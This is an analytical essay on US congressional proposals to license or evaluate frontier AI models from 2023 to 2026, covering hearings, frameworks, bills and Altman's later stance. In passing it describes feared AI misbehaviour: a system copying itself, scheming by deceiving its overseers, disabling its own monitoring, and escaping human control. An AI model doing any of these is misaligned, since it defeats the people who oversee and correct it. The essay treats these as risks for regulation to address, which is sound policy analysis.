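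Bengio asked outright that people and organisations be required to hold a licence to work on powerful AI. They would have to assess and reduce possible harms and allow independent audits, and systems with unacceptable risks would face restrictions. He wanted a single agency, partly because nobody could yet write the rules that would be needed in three years. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad abilities, which they had once thought decades or centuries away. He told the senators that the right rules might make a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control, 100 times less likely. He did not explain how he calculated the figure, and it is best read as an expert's guess.

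Bengio came closer than Amodei to addressing growth. He listed four things governments could act on, including a system's "raw intellectual power", which depends on its algorithms, computing resources and data. He did not propose a cap on training compute, though that would be an obvious way to act on it. As an immediate step, he suggested stopping companies from releasing more large pretrained models for anyone to download.

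Russell supported licensing and a national agency, but put more weight on forced recalls. If a system broke one of a list of rules, such as by copying itself or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the government would take it off the market until its developer could show that the system would never do so again. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described the internal workings of large language models as largely impossible to understand. If he was right, no developer in 2023 could have provided that proof, and a recalled chatbot might have stayed off the market permanently.

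Russell accepted this consequence. He estimated that companies trying to build AGI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No public agency could match that, but a company that might go out of business after a recall would have to spend its own money on understanding its systems. Of the July proposals, his proposal would probably have slowed the leading developers most, because they might have had to redesign their models before selling them, but it would not have limited how fast they trained new ones.

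None of the witnesses at the hearing asked for a pause or a growth limit. Blumenthal mentioned a pause only to say, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. Amodei, who would call for speed limits in 2026, said in 2023 that the government had to move fast. He also responded to the fear of losing to China, arguing that keeping advanced chips and models away from adversaries would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies.

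### Who would need a licence

The senators published their framework on 8 September. In *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023), Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections. Kang (2023) reported in the New York Times article *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the senators had drawn on the two earlier hearings and planned to introduce bills based on the framework. IBM and Google had already argued against a new oversight office.

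*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is about 500 words long in the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. It has five parts, and the first, on licensing, is five sentences long. The licensing part covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", for which the senators gave GPT-4 as an example, and companies that develop models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small firm developing a simple face-matching program would therefore have come under the same licensing regime as OpenAI.

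The senators did not set a threshold in compute, capability, company size or number of users. Their example of a "sophisticated" model, GPT-4, could support two different rules. One would cover any model at least as capable as GPT-4, and would apply to more developers every year as better methods made that level cheaper to reach. The other would cover only models close to the most advanced of the day, so it would continue to apply to only a few leading companies and would eventually exclude GPT-4 itself.

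The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that welcomed the licensing plan, argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that a bill would need specific criteria, which the oversight body should adjust as training became more efficient. It also suggested a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as software for detecting fraud. The exemption would have eased the burden on many developers in the high-risk group, but it would also have reduced scrutiny of the non-catastrophic harms that were the reason for including that group.

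The framework is less clear about requiring a licence than its heading suggests. The heading refers to a "licensing regime", but the first sentence requires companies only "to register" with the oversight body. The next sentence makes registering information about models one of the requirements for a licence, and a later one mentions companies "seeking licenses". Together, these sentences probably mean that a company must apply and can be refused. But a drafter who wanted a weaker law could have quoted only the first sentence and required no more than registration. The "or" in Altman's written statement in May allowed a similar choice.

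The framework also does not specify what a company is barred from doing without a licence. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only companies with licences could work on models like GPT-4, which would mean they needed a licence before training. The framework's word "developing" supports that reading. But the only check it ties to a particular stage is testing before deployment, which fits a licence to release a model.

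### What a licence would require

To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. At a hearing in July, Blumenthal had compared incident reporting to the system for reporting aviation accidents. All three witnesses supported incident reporting, and Amodei did not expect it to hold back innovation.

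The framework would require companies to maintain a testing programme, which is a weaker condition than requiring their models to pass tests. Altman had wanted models to meet stated thresholds, and Amodei had wanted them to pass before release. A company could run its tests, record worrying results and still meet the framework's condition, unless its risk management programme required it to stop. The framework also does not specify who should do the testing. Blumenthal had raised this in July, contrasting Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more that the regulator could replace a test that turned out not to work.

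The conditions describe how a company runs itself, so the licence seems to apply to the company rather than to each model. A company would therefore face any wait for approval only once.

The framework would let the oversight body itself audit companies that applied for licences, whereas Altman had wanted auditors from outside both the company and the agency. It does not mention audits after a company has its licence, though the body would presumably need them to check that the four programmes continued. It also does not mention withdrawing a licence, which Altman and Graham had agreed in May should be possible. The requirement to "maintain" the programmes implies that a company could lose its licence by dropping them, but a law would have to establish that power and the procedure for using it.

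Other agencies would share enforcement, and the senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. Both men had held that office, and Blumenthal spoke of their "deep and abiding affection" for its powers. The framework contains no preemption provision, so states could have continued to pass their own AI laws.

The last sentence of the licensing section reflects Hawley's old complaint about captured regulators. It would require staff to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to guard against capture and the "revolving door", in which officials leave for jobs in the industry they regulated. The senators did not specify the rules. A ban on owning shares, like the one in the Warren–Graham bill, would have been simple to write, but a ban on later jobs in the industry might have made it harder to hire experts, who were already scarce. The framework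 also sets no budget for the agency, although Blumenthal had warned in May that an agency without money and expertise would be useless.

### No timetable and no growth limit

The framework does not limit the pace of AI development. It has no cap on the yearly growth of compute or capability, no minimum wait between models and no pause. It also lacks the usual deadlines of a licensing law, such as a date by which existing developers must apply or a period in which the oversight body must decide.

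The body would have had to "monitor and report on technological developments" and the economic effects of AI, including on jobs. If it had found that models were improving dangerously fast, it could have told Congress, but nothing in the text would have let it respond by slowing developers down. Any delay would have come from the time it took to decide on applications, which the senators left to a future bill.

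### Liability, exports, transparency and consumers

The second part would make AI companies liable when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that a court can recognise. The oversight body could act against them, and victims could sue. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and would directly ban some harms that had already appeared, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

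The third part would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. This would have slowed foreign developers instead of American ones. It is the only part that directly addresses the objection that rivals would overtake the United States if it regulated AI.

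The fourth part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents.

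The last part, on consumers and children, would give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and put "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Companies that use AI for important decisions would need "safety brakes". In July Blumenthal had used the same phrase, which he credited to Microsoft, for a way to shut down an out-of-control system. The framework's examples are telling people that AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. These would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but would not stop a model copying itself to other computers.

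### What the senators took from each proposal

Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified". The text contains no attributions, so the matches in the table are based on similarity.

| Element of the framework | Closest earlier proposal | What the senators changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced general-purpose models | Altman's licence above a capability threshold | Dropped the listed capabilities, pass marks and outside auditors |
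| Licence for high-risk uses | Montgomery's precision regulation | Replaced her self-assessment with a licence |
| Testing and incident reports | Marcus's safety review and monitoring agency | Dropped the audience threshold, the weighing of benefits against harms, and recalls |
| Right to sue, and no Section 230 protection | Hawley's plan in May | Added enforcement by the oversight body |
| Export controls | Hawley's June principles | Dropped the ban on importing Chinese AI technology |
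| Notice that a system is AI, and disclosure of training data | Montgomery, with Marcus on data | Added a public database |
| Limits for children | Hawley's June principles | Replaced a block on offering generative AI to children with unspecified limits |

Altman's influence is clearest in the choice of a licence, but the senators left out his tests for self-replication and other dangerous abilities, which separated dangerous models from merely advanced ones. Montgomery's influence is easy to miss because IBM opposed a new office, but the framework adopts her idea that high-risk uses need special rules. It gives enforcement of those rules to the kind of agency she had been reluctant to support.

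The framework also omits the international agency and the public funding for research on trustworthy AI that Marcus wanted. Blumenthal himself had opened the July hearing by calling for a regulator that would invest in research on countermeasures against out-of-control AI, but the body in the framework would only monitor and report.

### Microsoft's support and Nvidia's doubts

Four days after publishing the framework, the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step in the right direction" and considered licensing indispensable for some high-risk cases, though not enough for every problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hawley asked him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot,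 which both men believed was 13. Smith would not commit to that, and said he was not asking for trust, because there would be a licensing obligation. Hawley replied that there was no such obligation "right now."

Jon Ossoff asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at the time or every model above a fixed level of capability, which the framework had left open. Smith called this one of the critical questions and did not choose. He said a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and would be fairly easy to regulate because there would be only a few like it. But a university researcher might build a small open model that did four things well, one of which might be helping to create a virus. A rule covering only the most advanced models would miss the small one, and a rule broad enough to include it might burden thousands of harmless models.

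Ossoff then asked who would need the licence, and for what. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended.

Boeing needs approval for each new type of aircraft, so on Smith's analogy each new AI model would need its own certificate. That is stricter than the framework's single licence for the company, but it would allow training to continue throughout. Smith also wanted to avoid a system in which the government would "slow everything down". Microsoft had an interest in the answer because it was a major investor in OpenAI, with a reported stake that Hawley had put at close to 49 per cent.

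Dally accepted stricter licensing for AI in high-risk sectors, such as a model that chooses medical treatments, but doubted that the government could regulate the creation of models. He told Ossoff that most models would fit on a large USB drive and that developers could train them in data centres anywhere, so "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". He dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction and said people could stay safe by keeping a human between an AI system and any serious harm.

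Because a finished model is easy to copy, regulators have a reason to act before its release, and training a leading model is still hard to hide. Dally's stronger point was that developers could move abroad. He said no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, whereas Altman had told Durbin in May that few chips were competitive for the largest models. Smith, who testified alongside Dally, named Nvidia's chips as one of three technologies in which the United States led the world. Nvidia also stood to lose sales if Congress tightened export controls, though that does not make Dally's argument wrong.

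### Hartzog's half measures

Hartzog called the usual proposals for AI "half measures", meaning they were necessary but not sufficient. They included audits, assessments and certifications, which he expected companies to turn into box-ticking exercises that left their business models untouched. He also argued that transparency alone would not make anyone accountable, and that a system that worked equally well on everyone could still help the powerful dominate people.

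Hartzog praised the framework for using many different tools, but his criticism applies to its licence, whose four conditions are mostly procedures. A company could follow all of them and still build something he thought should not exist. For example, the senators would have licensed facial recognition, which he considered too dangerous for anyone to use safely. He wanted at least a ban on biometric surveillance in public places, and he also wanted to outlaw emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring.

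For other systems, Hartzog wanted duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not negotiate away, and liability for defective design. His test was "if you can't make it safe, it shouldn't exist." Applying that test to the most advanced models could have set an absolute limit on how advanced AI could be, because nobody could prove at the time that those models were safe. He did not apply it that way, and he wanted to ban only particular uses of AI.

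Mazie Hirono asked what avoiding half measures could mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything. Smith replied that everyone would first have to define a half measure. Hartzog later gave a more helpful answer, that a half measure is one that leaves the financial incentives alone. By that standard, the framework's right to sue goes further than its licensing requirement, because a large damages award changes what is profitable.

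### Could one agency do it all?

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, responded that to license companies properly, the government would first need to define the key elements of safety and responsibility, and the harms that companies must reduce before release. CSET suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of cases in which AI has caused harm. The database would give a regulator evidence of what goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to dangers that have not yet happened, including the biological attacks Amodei feared. CSET was open to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software.

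Anna Lenhart, a University of Maryland researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that the framework was refreshing after years of senators asking experts what to do. But she did not see how one body could know enough to oversee AI in self-driving cars, health care and housing. Smith proposed dividing the work, so that the FDA would still approve drugs and would learn to assess AI for that purpose, while the new agency handled the most advanced models. That answers much of Lenhart's objection, but only if the framework's second group, high-risk uses, is narrowed, since most of those uses already fall under another regulator.

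### No bill by the end of 2023

Blumenthal opened the September hearing by saying he hoped for legislation "by the end of this year". Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported a slightly more modest goal of having a detailed proposal ready for Congress by then. Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce a bill in 2023 to create the licensing regime.

Kennedy had predicted as much at the hearing. He said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and expected them to take "baby steps". He and Brian Schatz had a bill that would only require disclosure of when content came from AI and who owned the system. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Klobuchar and two other senators in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. That bill and the earlier Section 230 bill each covered a part of the framework that a senator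 could explain in a sentence and introduce separately. Senators would have to answer Ossoff's questions before they could do the same with licensing.

The day after the hearing, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer began a separate series of closed forums on AI, with Altman and Elon Musk among the first guests. Hawley complained to Kang that the first forum was not public. The forums continued until at least 6 December, when Russell (2023) contributed *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* to one on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer's group of four senators eventually produced a framework that left most of the drafting to committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

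Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee continued to gather evidence after the framework, questioning former employees of OpenAI and Google in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In 2025, the two senators introduced a bill on advanced AI. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, described its central duty as submitting systems for government testing before deployment.

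## Two Senate bills on frontier models, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a numerical threshold for deciding which AI models should need a licence. None of the four sat on Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office described the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of future AI models.

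The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the compute threshold from Executive Order 14110 and wanted the government to re-evaluate it regularly.

A developer would have had to send an oversight body a notice, which is a form of registration, before starting a training run, and get a licence before releasing the model. The body could have considered only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, so it could not have refused a licence because a chatbot was biased or gave false information about elections.

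The licence would have had tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. The oversight body could let a developer sell access to a model running on the developer's own computers but forbid it to publish the model for download. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

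The senators did not settle who would run the system, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a joint body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such investments for national security risks. They also asked for comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the plan but wanted it to cover more than misuse. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI argued that AI systems that people struggle to control could cause a catastrophe even if their users mean well.

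### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024, Romney introduced a bill based on the framework, with the same three colleagues and the Democrat Maggie Hassan. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the requirement that a model be general-purpose or designed for a dangerous field. It added radiological threats to the list of risks. The senators did not take up MIRI's suggestion, and the bill barred officials from requiring developers to use the official evaluation to test for any other risk.

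The bill would therefore not have covered a specialised biology model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Brad Smith of Microsoft had warned Ossoff about this gap in 2023.

The bill also limited its definition to models "accessible to users in the United States". This was presumably meant to cover foreign developers, but it fits poorly with a review before release, since an unreleased model is arguably not yet accessible to users. A court would probably have read the phrase to include models that a developer planned to offer to Americans, since otherwise the bill's main duties would have started too late.

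A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have enforced the law. The president would have appointed its head, an under secretary with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules and set their pay, which might have helped with the shortage of experts that Blumenthal and Kennedy had worried about. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

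Within a year, the office would have had to design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Officials would have estimated how well a person could create one of the listed threats without a covered model, and the evaluation would have measured how much the new model added to that baseline. But a person without a covered model could still use AI models below the threshold. As those improved, the baseline would rise, and a new model would have to be more dangerous for the evaluation to show an increase.

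The bill did not require a licence to train a model, and it also dropped the framework's requirement for notice before a training run. Developers would still have had to follow official standards for reducing the listed risks during training, including when choosing data, and for protecting their models from theft. Owners of data centres capable of more than about 10^20 operations per second would have had to report their locations, so the office would have known where a large training run could take place, but not necessarily when one began.

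The bill also did not require a licence to release a model, a large change from the April framework. A developer would have had to evaluate the model and send the results to the office with a written notice. The office could then have reviewed the model and forbidden its release if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. If the office did not respond, the developer could have gone ahead, whereas under a licence it would have had to wait for approval. Hassan's office advertised this as a "presumption of approval", though that phrase is not in the bill.

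Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Other breaches, such as failing to send the notice, would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. They chose the Energy Department, another of the four options in the April 2024 framework. The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Similarly, under the 2024 bill, the commerce secretary would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years but could not have made them. The Center for AI Policy had wanted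 the oversight body itself to make such changes.

The department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would run classified tests, including attempts by experts to get around a model's safeguards, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found in testing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

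Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the energy secretary any information the programme needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and the fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The 2024 bill had set $1 million a day as the maximum fine.

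The bill forbids developers that have not cooperated from releasing a model, but it does not specify a result that the model must achieve. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the text contains no such criteria. If a developer took part fully and the tests showed that its model could help to build a weapon, the bill would not give the department the power to stop the release. Hawley similarly described the bill's purpose as making sure that "Congress and the American people can be better informed about potential risks".

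Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). His description goes further than the text but has some basis, because the bill does not explain what taking part involves, when a developer has done enough, or how long the tests may last. An energy secretary who wanted to keep a model off the market could keep asking for more information. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog that follows security legislation, made the milder argument that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty would amount to regulation in practice, even though the department would have no formal regulatory power.

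### Licensing as a recommendation

The 2025 bill mentions licensing only as part of a reporting requirement. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI, and update it every year. The plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for supervision, based on the test results. Read strictly, this wording would require officials to recommend licensing, but their recommendation would not bind anyone until Congress passed another law.

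If the Energy Department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test models, learn from the results and write the first plan. The bill provides no new money. Hawley and Blumenthal in effect left the department to decide which models should need a licence, a question Altman had left open in 2023, and set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations.

Other parts of the plan relate more directly to the pace of AI development. Officials would have to outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically and continuously. A government would need monitoring like this to enforce a growth limit. The plan would also have to account for improvements in algorithms.

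The programme would also have to propose options for "preventing or managing" artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including possible nationalisation. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. An option to prevent such a system could well involve an absolute ceiling on compute or capability, but the bill would not itself impose one, because it would only have officials prepare the options.

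### One model under both bills

Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it to the American public. Suppose also that officials have written the rules and set up the programmes each bill requires.

Under the 2024 bill, the company would have followed the official safety and security standards during training and reported how it did so. It would now run the government's evaluation, which this example assumes takes two weeks, and send in the results with its notice. If the office decided not to review the model, the company could release it straight away. The table shows how long the process could take if the office reviewed the model and refused permission, and the company challenged each decision the day it received it.

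| Step under the 2024 bill | Time allowed | Days since training ended |
|---|---|---|
| The company evaluates the model and sends its notice | 14 days (assumed) | 14 |
| The office reviews the model | 90 days | 104 |
| The office tells the company the result | 5 days | 109 |
| The office reviews the model again and gives the result | 95 days | 204 |
| The commerce secretary decides an appeal | 90 days | 294 |

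A company whose model passed the first review would wait at most about three and a half months, and one that succeeded only on appeal could wait nearly ten. A company that failed the first review could also skip the second and appeal at once, which would bring a decision by day 199. These figures assume that the office accepts the notice on the day it arrives. The 90 days for the first review start only on acceptance, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice, so the office could add to the delay by repeatedly finding notices incomplete.

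The company might also not have to wait for the review to finish. The bill forbids the release of a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid release during a review. A company could send its notice and publish the model for download the same day. Any later prohibition would be almost useless, because copies would already have spread. The sponsors evidently meant developers to wait, since the bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review", and the Commerce Department could have required them to through its power to set timelines. But a court might not send someone to prison for breaking a rule that the law only implied.

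Under the 2025 bill, the company would join the Energy Department's programme, hand over whatever the secretary requested, let the department test the model, and then receive a report. Whether the company would have to wait for the report before releasing the model depends on what "participate" means. If joining and answering requests were enough, the company might release the model almost immediately. If it had to complete every test, the department could delay the release for as long as it liked, because the bill sets no deadline and creates no appeal. Unlike the 2024 bill, the 2025 bill gives officials neither a veto nor a timetable.

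Neither bill would stop the company from using the model internally during this time, because both define "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. The company could use the model to design its successor and start the next training run the day the last one ended. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would become about 3.7 times as large during the 294 days in the table. If the company won its appeal, its model would then be competing with much larger ones.

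The 2025 bill could accidentally cause a more general delay. It has no transition period, so the bar on release would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the programme that developers must join might not exist for another 90 days. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from releasing a model above the threshold until the programme existed. It might even cover models already on sale, because their developers continue to provide access to them. The department could shorten this pause by setting up the programme sooner, and a court would probably not hold developers to a duty they could not yet perform. The 2024 bill avoided the problem by having developers evaluate their models under regulations that the office would first have to issue.

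### What changed after the 2023 framework

Both bills would exempt GPT-4, the 2023 framework's example of a model that needed a licence, because OpenAI trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

| | 2023 framework | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill | September 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Models above 10^26 that are general-purpose or for dangerous fields | The same, if accessible to US users | Any AI system above 10^26 |
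| Before training | Possibly a licence | Notice to the government | Safety and security standards | Cooperation, if the secretary asks |
| Before release | Testing, and probably a licence | A tiered licence | Self-evaluation and notice | Taking part in the federal programme |
| Could officials refuse a model as unsafe? | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |

With a numerical threshold, developers can know in advance whether the law applies to them, which they could not with the example of GPT-4. The threshold also excludes most small developers, but not all, because both bills cover companies that adapt an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. The 2024 bill includes anyone who fine-tunes (further trains) a covered model, and the 2025 bill includes anyone who "substantially modifies" one. If a leading company released a model above 10^26 for download, a startup that adapted it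 for a few thousand dollars could be subject to the same law and fines as OpenAI.

The 2023 framework covered privacy, civil rights, elections and children. The 2024 bill replaced these with a short list of threats to national security, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill widened the list again. Its programme would collect data on weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It would also look for scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it, and for loss of control, which MIRI had wanted the senators behind the 2024 bill to include.

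The bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically qualify. The department would have to separate such mistakes from incidents like a model disabling its own monitoring, and the bill does not require it to grade incidents by severity.

Other parts of the 2023 framework went into separate bills. Nextgov reported that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one on personal data in July 2025. Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue when AI products harm them, the day after the evaluation bill. Neither frontier-model bill covers facial recognition or other high-risk uses, which the 2023 framework would have licensed, unless the system exceeds the compute threshold.

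The 10^26 threshold in both bills does not change from year to year, and a developer that exceeds it may make its next model ten or a hundred times larger. The 2024 bill's deadlines protect developers from delay by limiting how long officials may take over a review. They do not limit how soon a developer may train again.

When Romney introduced his bill, its sponsors could accurately say it covered only models "still yet to be developed". By the time Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs nine months later, developers had already released models above the threshold. If Congress left the threshold unchanged, the workload would keep growing, and the 2025 bill provided no new funding to handle it.

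### Support, opposition and no vote

Groups that wanted stronger rules welcomed the 2024 bill. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, called it the first federal bill to provide for "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation published similar praise in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. But the bill had almost no chance of passing. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists only its introduction and referral to the Commerce Committee, both on 19 December. That Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate. He had called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration when he announced it.

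The 2025 bill has lasted longer and attracted more criticism. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on MIRI's website, supported the bill as a way for the government to learn what companies were building before deciding how to regulate them. Its main criticism was that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous at either stage. It also called for the plan for permanent oversight to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were not building such a system.

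The first criticism is mostly right. The bill does count a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the energy secretary could demand information about a model that was still in training. But the company would not have to announce the run, and the secretary can't ask about a project the government doesn't know exists. The notice proposed in the April 2024 framework would have solved this.

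Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that companies would spend time and money protecting the public from their products instead of keeping America's lead in AI. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation criticised a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican member of the 2023 subcommittee. The draft, nearly 300 pages long, included the same Energy Department programme. The foundation pointed out that the Commerce Department already had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. It saw no reason to build a second testing centre, especially without funding.

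The foundation's strongest objection was about theft. A leading model may cost billions of dollars to develop, yet its weights fit on a small drive, and every copy gives foreign spies another target. The April 2024 framework had listed the Energy Department's experience with classified information as a reason to choose it, but the department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. The bill allows but does not require the secretary to request the weights, so officials could avoid this risk by testing a model on the developer's own computers, though the developer could not insist on it.

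Blackburn also became a co-sponsor of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that she sat on the Commerce Committee, which had to consider the bill first, and said her support might be enough to get it a hearing there unless the AI industry's opposition stopped it. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the bill's referral to that committee in September 2025 as the latest action. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

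## What Altman and OpenAI said about licensing after 2023

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models.

Altman appeared at the committee's hearing, "Winning the AI Race", with Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of AMD, a chip designer, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. He criticised SB 1047, a failed California safety bill, comparing it to a state office for registering cars. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, he then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for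 AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz's question was loaded. Altman could have rejected a heavy-handed process and still supported a light one, and the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly through duties on developers, not licences. But he did not mention his earlier proposal or describe any approval process he would accept. Tech Policy Press overstated Altman's position when it said he opposed any requirement for developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process.

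Most of Altman's answer to Cruz was about rules other than licensing. He named compute, algorithms and data as the three things a developer needs, and warned against laws that would restrict training data or stop companies from building infrastructure. A licence to release a finished model would do neither. He gave a reason more relevant to licensing when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had a running joke that each new product was "not available in the EU", because releasing a model there required a long process, and that Europeans were some months behind as a result. A licence to release might cause a similar delay.

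Altman wanted the industry to work out standards, which a government body could then adopt. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set them. The other three witnesses said yes, and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. When Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He said people want to trust AI as they trust an aeroplane, without testing it themselves. The comparison undercut his answer to Cruz, since passengers trust aircraft partly because a regulator has approved them. Altman himself had used air travel as an example of licensing in 2023.

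Smith had changed his emphasis too. In September 2023 he had called licensing indispensable for some high-risk cases, but he now agreed with Altman and warned that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation".

### The bargain OpenAI offered in March 2025

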